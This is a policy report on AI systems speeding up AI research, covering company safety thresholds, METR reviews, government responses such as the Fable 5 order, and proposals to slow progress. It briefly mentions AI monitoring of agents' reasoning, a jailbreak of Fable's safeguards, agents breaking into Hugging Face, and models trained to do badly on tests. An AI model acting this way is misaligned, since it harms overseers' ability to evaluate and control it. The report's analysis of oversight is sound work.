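The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the companies' plan will not be ready in time. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown. The group doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI speeding up their work. It therefore favours a pause in AI research and development while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

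This position doesn't depend on b being lower than a. Keeping b/a at 1 only preserves the amount of safety work each generation used to get, which may never have been enough. Suppose aligning a superintelligence would take another twenty years at the old pace of safety research. If superintelligence is two years away, safety research has to go ten times as fast to finish in time, but only twice as fast if a slowdown extends the two years to ten. More time also helps with the serial research and slow judgements that extra agents do little to speed up.

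Good behaviour in current models is only partly reassuring. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for readers at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Methods that work while people can still understand and correct a model may not work once they can't.

The weak point in Lifland's argument is that nobody knows how much work remains, so "many years" is a judgement. A long pause would also be less useful if, as Pachocki suggests, some of the necessary discoveries require stronger models. This is a bigger problem for a complete stop than for a slowdown, which would still give researchers better models and more time to study each one.

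Some of this disagreement could be tested. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, and comparing the agents' judgements with what the human researchers eventually found. If agents did as well on this test as on tasks with a score, the companies' plan would look much more realistic. If they produced convincing but wrong conclusions that reviewers accepted, more AI labour could leave people more confident without making the next model any safer.

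## Company rules triggered by faster AI research

A developer could decide in advance what to do if its progress gets too fast for testing and safety research to keep up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each put something like this into a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company plans to take when its models reach them. Most thresholds in these frameworks are for capabilities that testers can check one model at a time, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A speed threshold depends on the pace of the company's research as a whole, so testing a single model can't settle whether the company has crossed it.

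### How fast is too fast

The most detailed rule is in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic can cross its threshold for automated AI research in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the company could "observe or expect" overall capability to improve at double the earlier rate.

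The earlier rate is the fastest Anthropic sustained, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed much to its research. The new rate must also be double what the company would otherwise have expected. It must be plausible that AI, rather than extra staff or chips, caused a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

In Anthropic's example, a developer's effective compute used to grow ninefold a year. At double that rate, it grows 81-fold in one year, which used to take two.

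Anthropic has revised this definition twice in 2026. In April it clarified wording that readers had found unclear. In July it decided that AI could double the pace of research without crossing the threshold. For example, if ideas became so hard to find that progress would have halved without AI, and AI brought it back to the old rate, Anthropic would not count this. The pace might then stay constant, and the company wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. It admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

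OpenAI set a much higher bar in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a level for AI that substantially accelerates progress compared with historical rates, but gives no number.

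| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed threshold | 2x | 5x for several months | "Substantial", with no number |
| Baseline | Fastest sustained rate before AI helped much | 2024 | Historical rates |
| Who decides | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | The company's own governance bodies |
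| Main consequence | More precautions and outside review; delay only in some competitive situations | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Tighter security, and a safety case before large-scale use |

All three companies measure their own speed. If safety research becomes 1.5 times as fast, each model generation gets 75% as much of it as before at Anthropic's 2x threshold, but only 30% as much at OpenAI's 5x threshold. OpenAI gives four weeks per generational improvement as an example of the 5x pace, so after three months at that pace it would already have made about three improvements.

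According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a "potential early warning". Its concern is that effective compute could grow by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion within a year. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a thousandfold gain requires 3.1 times the old pace. OpenAI's threshold of five times the old pace would give a gain of about 59,000 times, so a developer that waited for it would be well inside the range that worries Anthropic.

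### What a developer must do once it crosses the line

Anthropic's threshold for AI research used to have stronger consequences. When the company added it in October 2024, its policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

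*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. So the old pledge was weaker than many people thought, though Anthropic would still have had to change its rules publicly to break it.

The current policy lists four precautions that Anthropic plans to complete by the time it crosses the threshold:

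- ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers
- "eyes on everything", meaning central logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for signs of trouble
- systematic assessments of Claude's alignment
- an internal search for jailbreaks that outperforms the bug bounty programme.

An automated system achieved the last of these in October. In August, monitoring was still some way short of "eyes on everything". One AI monitor read the output, including the reasoning, of most agents in the most common coding tools. Another, which also saw the prompts, read only a quarter of the exchanges in which an action might have had a serious effect. Staff then reviewed about 50 suspicious sessions a week by hand. Mowshowitz doubts that even the full list of precautions would be enough.

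If Anthropic crosses the threshold and redacts so much of its risk report that readers can't judge it, it must also get an outside review. Reviewers must see every section with almost no redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

The policy requires a delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model as capable, and must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Neither situation seems likely soon. OpenAI's pretraining has also sped up, which makes a clear lead hard to prove, and Anthropic would rarely know enough about its competitors' precautions to show that the second applies.

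Anthropic says it would also strongly consider a pause in other situations, and it has a voluntary waiting period that is not part of the July policy. But the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the decision for the threshold itself. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve a risk report only if its argument relies heavily on other developers posing similar risks anyway.

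### One threshold through 2026

Anthropic's threshold had its first serious trial in 2026, as the company's position moved from confident denial to near-acceptance in nine months.

| Date | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's risk report | Risk from automated research very low |
| April | Anthropic, on Mythos Preview | Threshold not crossed, but less confidence than for any earlier model |
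| May | METR | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Early November | Anthropic's share-offering document | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | July's models had plausibly crossed it |
| 6 November | Cotra | It looks as though Anthropic has already crossed it |

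Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Most tests of how well a model could work alone had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why the answers meant little. The lowest probability anyone could choose was "<50%". If all sixteen had thought the chance was 40%, the results would have been the same as if they had all thought it was zero. The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule the capability out.

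Five participants at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them, but not the participants whose answers were reassuring, and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR considered this a significant problem with the original report. METR had no reason to think Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

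METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It was reassured by its own tests and by months of people using Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a field of research. Outsiders can't gather that kind of evidence about a model that stays inside the company. The review was also already out of date when METR finished it on 27 April, almost three weeks after Anthropic had announced the much stronger Mythos Preview.

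Anthropic was already less sure about Mythos Preview. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on the model's safety document, reports that the model beat top human performance on every automated research task in Anthropic's tests. Those tests could therefore no longer distinguish between strong models, and Anthropic again surveyed its staff, this time 18 people.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered the models it had on 15 July, including one called Model 2. Staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, but the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

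Anthropic used a test called CoBench to judge whether models could replace its researchers. In the test, a model has to find the root causes of technical problems the company has already solved. Model 2 found the root cause of 62.8% of the problems, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

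Yet Model 2 was only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on AECI, the company's general capability index, or about a month's progress. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't train it in a wide range of other skills. If so, a general index can understate progress in the skills that matter most for speeding up research.

Anthropic publicly concluded that it had not reached a doubling, though SiliconANGLE notes that it was less confident than before. Anthropic and METR disagreed less about the evidence than about how to summarise it. The private report's central estimate was just below two, and according to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In November, METR found it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had privately accepted that possibility in August.

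METR's terms had also improved by then. In May, Anthropic could veto the whole review. It still had that right in October, when *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report without extra internal access. Anthropic didn't use its veto either time. METR had far more data for the November review.

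### Has Anthropic crossed it?

Cotra compared METR's acceleration estimate with the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The policy requires only that AI plausibly caused much of the doubling, and METR guesses that AI now causes about 80% of the acceleration, well above that requirement.

The doubling is less certain, since METR's range for the acceleration extends well above and below 2x. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that it also fits a jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace, which would still be a lasting acceleration but less than a doubling.

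The choice of baseline also matters. In the online comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have been later to get the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, its recent pace looks fast compared with its own past but much less unusual compared with OpenAI's.

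This is a good explanation for how the acceleration began, but it doesn't explain METR's view that AI is the main cause now. Anthropic could also have crossed the threshold even if this explanation is right, since more than one cause can be plausible.

Because the evidence is so uncertain, whether the threshold counts as crossed depends on where the policy places the burden of proof. Anthropic's 2024 policy required an "affirmative case" that its models were sufficiently far from each threshold. With a central estimate just below two, that case would have been very hard to make. Under the current policy, the threshold counts as crossed when Anthropic determines that it has been, so the same estimate allows Anthropic to conclude that it hasn't.

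Mowshowitz expects any developer that crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way to change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. The July revision doesn't seem to have changed the August report's result, because it excluded cases where overall progress stays constant, and Anthropic's progress was speeding up. The timing still looks awkward, since the revision came a week before the date the report covers.

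### Why a change of pace shows up late

A developer can measure a model's capability as soon as it has the model, but it needs several models to measure how fast capability is improving. Suppose a developer finishes one model each quarter, and each model normally scores 3 points higher on a capability index than the last. On 1 January the pace doubles to 6 points a quarter. Each score could be wrong by about 2 points in either direction, similar to the uncertainty in Epoch AI's score for Gemini 3 Pro.

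| Latest model | Progress over the past year, compared with the old pace | Likely range for the new pace, using only models since the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | 1.25x | Unknown, with only one model |
| End of June | 1.5x | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| End of September | 1.75x | 1.5x to 2.5x |
| End of December | 2x | 1.7x to 2.3x |

The March model is 3 points above the old trend, but a single lucky improvement would look the same. The developer can't be fairly confident that the pace has risen by at least half until September, and by then it has made eighteen months of progress in nine months. A comparison based on the whole past year doesn't show the doubling until December. Even then, the developer can't be sure that the pace is above 2x rather than slightly below.

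These conditions are favourable because the developer knows exactly what the old trend was and when it changed. Mowshowitz notes that estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic rose from at least 1.5x in late September to METR's 1.9x in early November. The faster trend appears to have begun in October 2025, about thirteen months before outsiders got a detailed assessment of it.

Publication adds to the delay. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each can describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier. METR published its verdict on the models of 15 July sixteen weeks after that date, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days later. The policy shortens the wait when Anthropic decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already covered, because it must then publish an analysis within 30 days.

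Companies could tie reports to AI progress rather than the calendar. In 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of post-training improvements. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold rise takes about 7.6 months. If the pace doubles, it takes 3.8 months, so assessments automatically become more frequent. But teams need time to do them well. Anthropic had previously used a three-month schedule for post-training improvements and found that it made teams favour frequent tests over better ones.

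The words "or expect" in Anthropic's threshold also let the company act on early signs, before the index has caught up. In May, METR recommended tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs. One leading indicator in the private August report implied almost a doubling, nearly three months before METR published its estimate. Early signs will cause some false alarms, so they suit precautions that a company can easily reverse, such as a short delay or an extra review.

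### An earlier proposal with a pause built in

In March 2025, Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposed that developers treat AI as very dangerous once it could make software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23, with a doubling as the warning sign. Developers would measure their progress every two months. If they had made three years of progress in eighteen months, plausibly because of AI, they would pause unless strong protections were already in place.

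For a company that used to halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, that means an eightfold reduction in eighteen months. Forethought chose such a long period to avoid reacting to a lucky streak, but waiting that long would make detection very slow. It therefore also allowed a faster version, in which one year of progress in six months is enough if AI is very likely the cause. A separate test would check whether AI could do many research tasks alone, in case the pace went from normal to dangerous too suddenly to be visible in a trend.

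Forethought and Anthropic both use a doubling of progress as the warning, but Forethought counts only software progress, while Anthropic also counts gains from larger training runs. If those runs supplied half of past progress, overall progress doubles only when software progress triples, which is the level Forethought considers dangerous. Anthropic's early warning could therefore come at about the point where Forethought wanted protections to be fully in place.

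Forethought also wanted a responsible outside organisation to approve any decision to rapidly accelerate capabilities progress. Anthropic's outside reviewers can criticise its decisions but not block them. Another proposal was a speed limit, under which each developer would work out how fast it could safely improve its models and promise not to go faster. Anthropic's policy has no such limit.

Forethought called its proposal a rough research note and left much of the detail open, including how to build the protections. It also accepted that a developer might have to break the speed limit to avoid falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Anthropic has the same worry about competitors, but its policy allows a developer that knows little about them to keep going, while Forethought's speed limit requires that developer to stay slow.

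## How quickly governments can respond

A company can rewrite its safety policy as soon as its leaders agree on the wording. Governments usually take longer because elections, public consultation, court review, hiring and treaty talks take time, and faster AI research does little to shorten them. When model generations arrive sooner, companies release more of them before a new law takes effect.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought make the most general version of this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and illustrate this by imagining the past hundred years compressed into ten. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours instead of 13 days, but the people managing it would have thought and argued no faster.

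The table shows how much progress, measured at the old pace, would happen in the time governments take to complete some common tasks. The 1.9x column uses METR's main estimate for Anthropic, and the last column uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario.

| Task | Time it takes | Progress in that time at 1.9x | Progress in that time at 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comment on a major US federal rule | 60 days | 4 months | 20 months |
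| Hiring a US federal employee | About 100 days | 6 months | 2.7 years |
| Making a major US federal rule | About 4 years | 7.6 years | 40 years |
| From the discovery of the ozone hole to a treaty in force | 3.6 years | 7 years | 36 years |

The four-year figure is an average for 16 rules that the US Government Accountability Office examined in 2009, the quickest of which took about a year. The ozone treaty is usually considered a fast success. The 1.9x column is closer to the present, though it describes AI models at one company rather than technology in general.

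In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn described a "cultural lag" between new technology and the customs and laws that have to adapt to it. Legal scholars now call this lag the pacing problem. David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why governments can't solve it just by starting earlier. While a technology is new, they can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people depend on it and changing it is expensive. Shorter intervals between model generations make this worse, because evidence about one model may arrive after the next has replaced it.

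### Emergencies and AI assistance

Governments can move much faster in an emergency. In March 1933, Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act and President Roosevelt signed it on the day it was introduced. The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But most House members voted on the banking bill without a copy to read. Both laws also followed a crisis everyone could see, whereas a fault in a model that a company uses only internally might give no such warning.

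Officials can also use AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June that directs US national security agencies to work with industry to make the best models broadly available to their staff. AI could help governments draft rules, read consultation responses and test models.

As in the research cycle, speeding up one part of rulemaking doesn't shorten the rest. Suppose a rule takes 24 months, half of it spent on drafting and analysis. If AI makes that half ten times as fast, the rule takes 13.2 months, a speedup of 1.8x. That would almost keep up with Anthropic's current pace, but even instant drafting and analysis could not raise the speedup above 2x. The other 12 months go to steps such as comment periods, which give other people time to respond. Those people could respond faster with AI, but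 a government would have to change its consultation rules before it could shorten these steps.

### One year in California, four in Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) passed and took effect quickly for a law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, and companies' duties began on 1 January 2026. Wiener had introduced an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, but Newsom vetoed it, so almost two years passed between the first attempt and the date those duties began.

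The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers added them during negotiations. Work on the accompanying Code of Practice took just over nine months, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

The last column below counts the new flagships and large steps among the releases listed in the first section, leaving out updates and variants.

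| Rule | Period | Length | Major releases in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, bill to duties | January 2025 to January 2026 | 12 months | 4 |
| SB 53, counting from SB 1047 | February 2024 to January 2026 | 23 months | 5 |
| EU Code of Practice, drafting to publication | September 2024 to July 2025 | 9 months | 2 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | April 2021 to August 2024 | 39 months | 3 |
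| EU AI Act, proposal to duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 to August 2025 | 51 months | 5 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to enforcement of those duties | April 2021 to August 2026 | 63 months | 8 |

If the EU again took 51 months to bring a new law's duties into effect, and AI progressed at 1.9 times the old pace, AI would make about eight years' worth of progress in that time. In the twelve months California took, it would make almost two years' worth.

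Both laws are less outdated than these counts make them look, because they also apply to models built after legislators wrote them. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report each time it releases a new frontier model. If releases become twice as frequent, the reports will too, without any amendment to the law.

Fixed compute thresholds become outdated much faster than duties of this kind. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a developer can match a 10^26 model two years later with about a ninth of the computation, well below California's threshold. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new act of parliament. In California, a state department will recommend updates each year from 2027, but the legislature would have to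 adopt them.

The two laws also differ on internal deployment. SB 53 requires the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, and to send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The EU's duties apply to models that developers put on the market, so a model used only for a company's own research mostly falls outside them. But developers that sign the Code agree to assess a model's risks during development if they intend to release it.

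Putting a law into practice takes more time. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November review for the Carnegie Endowment, examined how California should carry out SB 53. Ten months after the law's duties began, the review still listed among the important choices which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. According to the review, the state also needs more capacity for evaluation, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research.

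Lawmakers face what has been called an "evidence dilemma", much like Collingridge's: they may lock in bad policy if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. California's SB 53 is meant to reduce the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose their reasoning, and the state checks what they report. This could help lawmakers pass the next law sooner and make it more suitable. New York and Illinois have already drawn on California's approach.

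The state also needs people who can understand the incident reports, and it competes for them with the companies it oversees. One of the review's writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5

The US government moved much faster in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

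This order was binding and covered models already on sale. Anthropic had worked with the US government and other testers for weeks before the launch, but that did not prevent a sudden reversal. The government never published its reasons. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company said other public models, such as GPT-5.5, could produce the same results.

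Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders can't check its account without seeing the order or the government's evidence. Its objection to the procedure is easier to assess. Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a process with clear, public rules.

The government did not publish its legal basis either. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent chip exporters letters of this kind, but had never used one so broadly.

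The restrictions lasted 18 days. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) quotes a letter of 30 June in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

If Just Security is right about the legal basis, this speed depended on a law that Congress had passed eight years earlier. A government can take years to get a new power but can use an existing one in an afternoon. However, an old power may fit a new problem badly. An export rule could exclude foreigners from Fable, but it was a clumsy response to a jailbreak that Americans could use just as well.

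### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

On 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. OpenAI said it had started with a limited preview at the government's request and had shared the participants' names with the government. According to The Information, chief executive Sam Altman went further in a memo to staff, saying the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

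The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed that, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

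The official was probably right about the law, since nobody has pointed to an order that required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had just watched its main rival lose access to its customers, so it would have had good reason to cooperate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that a supposedly voluntary programme had become a licensing system in practice.

However, fear of a similar order can't be the whole explanation. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models. Altman also told staff that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

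### A framework the public can't read

The administration was meanwhile trying to replace these improvised arrangements with a standing process. On 2 June, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to design one. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Trump had shelved an earlier version less than two weeks before. That version would have given the government access to models 90 days before release, while the final order allows up to 30 days.

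*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order as printed in the Federal Register, counts the 30 days back from the date a developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". News reports usually count them back from public release instead. If those partners have the model for a few weeks before its public release, the government may see it well over a month before the public does.

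The process applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency identifies using a secret test of cyber ability. A model could therefore be exceptionally good at AI research and still fall outside the process. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop the test but no new money. By comparison, AISI needed five months to build its hardest cyber range.

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing. A later section preserves agencies' existing powers, so the government can still use other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict Fable ten days after the president signed the order, which describes access as voluntary.

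Officials met companies on 4 August to go over the framework, 63 days after the order. That was very fast for a new federal process, but longer than the 30 days between the releases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the White House planned to share the framework only with companies that might take part. Open-weight models were exempt at that point, although Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials were considering whether to add them.

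On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which they signed, accepted that some details might need to stay secret. It raised concerns that a framework known only to the largest developers could put smaller ones at a disadvantage, and that Congress was writing AI legislation without seeing how the existing process worked. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered.

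Keeping the questions in a cyber test secret can make the test more useful, because developers can't train their models to pass a test they haven't seen. This is a much weaker reason to hide the deadlines, how officials choose trusted partners, or what happens when the government and a developer disagree.

The Congressional Research Service also points out that developers can decline to take part, that officials may define covered models too narrowly, and that the review may be too short to find a problem. The 30-day limit is slightly longer than the EU guidance of 20 working days for testers, but it is a maximum, so a developer can offer less.

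### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems
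- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure problems are fixed.

Unlike the August framework, the accord covers training as well as release, and its text is public. It also includes some developers that have published much less about their safety work than Anthropic or OpenAI. But it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, and agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

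An outside auditor could help significantly if it had access like METR's at Anthropic. But the accord lets a company decide how much an auditor sees, and nobody can fine a company that ignores the auditor's findings. The accord also sets no limit on the pace of development.

### Speed, authority and internal use

| Route | How long it took | Legal force | What the public can read | Internal use of models |
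|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 12 months from bill to duties | State law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | The law and companies' published frameworks | Covered, with regular summaries to the state |
| EU AI Act and Code | 51 months to duties, 63 to enforcement | Law, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million; signing the Code is voluntary | The law and the Code | Mostly outside, unless the developer intends to release the model |
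| Order on Fable 5 | 3 days after release; lifted 18 days later | Binding | Anthropic's account, but not the order | Foreign employees lost access |
| Request on GPT-5.6 | 13 days of limited access | None known | Statements from both sides | Unaffected |
| August framework | 63 days from order to company meeting | Voluntary | Only the executive order behind it | Not clearly covered |
| White House Accord | Took effect on signing | None | The full text | Controls during training |

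The argument that governments are too slow is much stronger for general laws than for decisions about a single model. In 2026 the US government restricted one model within three days of its release and delayed another by about two weeks. Acting this quickly meant that nobody outside the government could see the standard it applied, and a developer could not have known in advance how to meet it.

Fast measures can also be reversed quickly. President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump cancelled it in January 2025. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* therefore recommends that Congress pass a law that would bind future administrations too. A law could also set clear limits on any power to block releases, such as the one Amodei has since proposed.

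Even with a law in place, court review might slow the government's response. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that limits on AI research or on the release of models could count as prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before it occurs. American courts are very reluctant to allow these under the First Amendment. Anthropic complied with the order on Fable, and the government lifted it before any court had to decide that question. A longer restriction would be more likely to end up in court, and the case could continue after a newer model had replaced the restricted one.

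None of the fast American measures did much to limit how companies used their own models internally. Anthropic's American employees could keep using Fable while customers could not, and OpenAI could use GPT-5.6 throughout the preview. Limiting the release gave testers more time, but most of the research that shortens the time until the next model generation could continue.

SB 53 is the only binding measure here that clearly covers such use, but it works mainly through reports. If research moves at 1.9 times the old pace, developers make almost six months' worth of progress in the three months between summaries. California can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework, but SB 53 doesn't let the state order that developer to stop using a model.

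## Waiting periods, compute caps and pauses

Since July 2026, AI companies and outside groups have proposed several ways to slow AI research. Some would delay the use of the newest models in research, others would limit researchers' computing power, and the strictest would stop frontier research.

### From an open letter to the outline of a law

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, employees of the AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The 1,386 signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wanted the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to use it yet. They worried that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

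In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up work on its successors and because a group of agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a similar group could take over the internet within six to twelve months. The essay proposed evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic could adopt only the first of these on its own.

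In November, Amodei outlined a law with five parts:

- risk assessments each time a developer starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally
- mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders
- embedded evaluators
- a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a significantly more capable model may help improve future models
- a power to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

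Anthropic has adopted its own, shorter waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for capability research, though it may use it for safety and security work. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that over 100 more technical staff are moving to safety and security, and that Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

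OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a proposal on the same day. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that they want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August, covers stricter options, including a pause.

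| Proposal | What it restricts | For how long | Who would check | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's waiting period | Capability research with a new frontier model | 14 days per model | Anthropic, perhaps with embedded evaluators | Call the model a minor update |
| Waiting period in law | The same, at every frontier developer | 60–90 days per model, or longer | A government agency | Use the model on hidden machines |
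| Nine-month lag | AI research with any model trained less than nine months ago | As long as the rule lasts | Auditors inside the company | Buy research from a company the rule doesn't cover |
| Compute cap | Share of machines used for capability research | Until regulators raise it | An independent auditor | Label capability research as safety work |
| Capability-based blocking | Training or use of models beyond a threshold | Until safeguards are good enough | Government or licensed assessors | Train the model to do badly on tests |
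| Full pause | All frontier capability research | Until a better system is ready | Auditors inside the company | Generate training data for later |

### What a waiting period costs a developer

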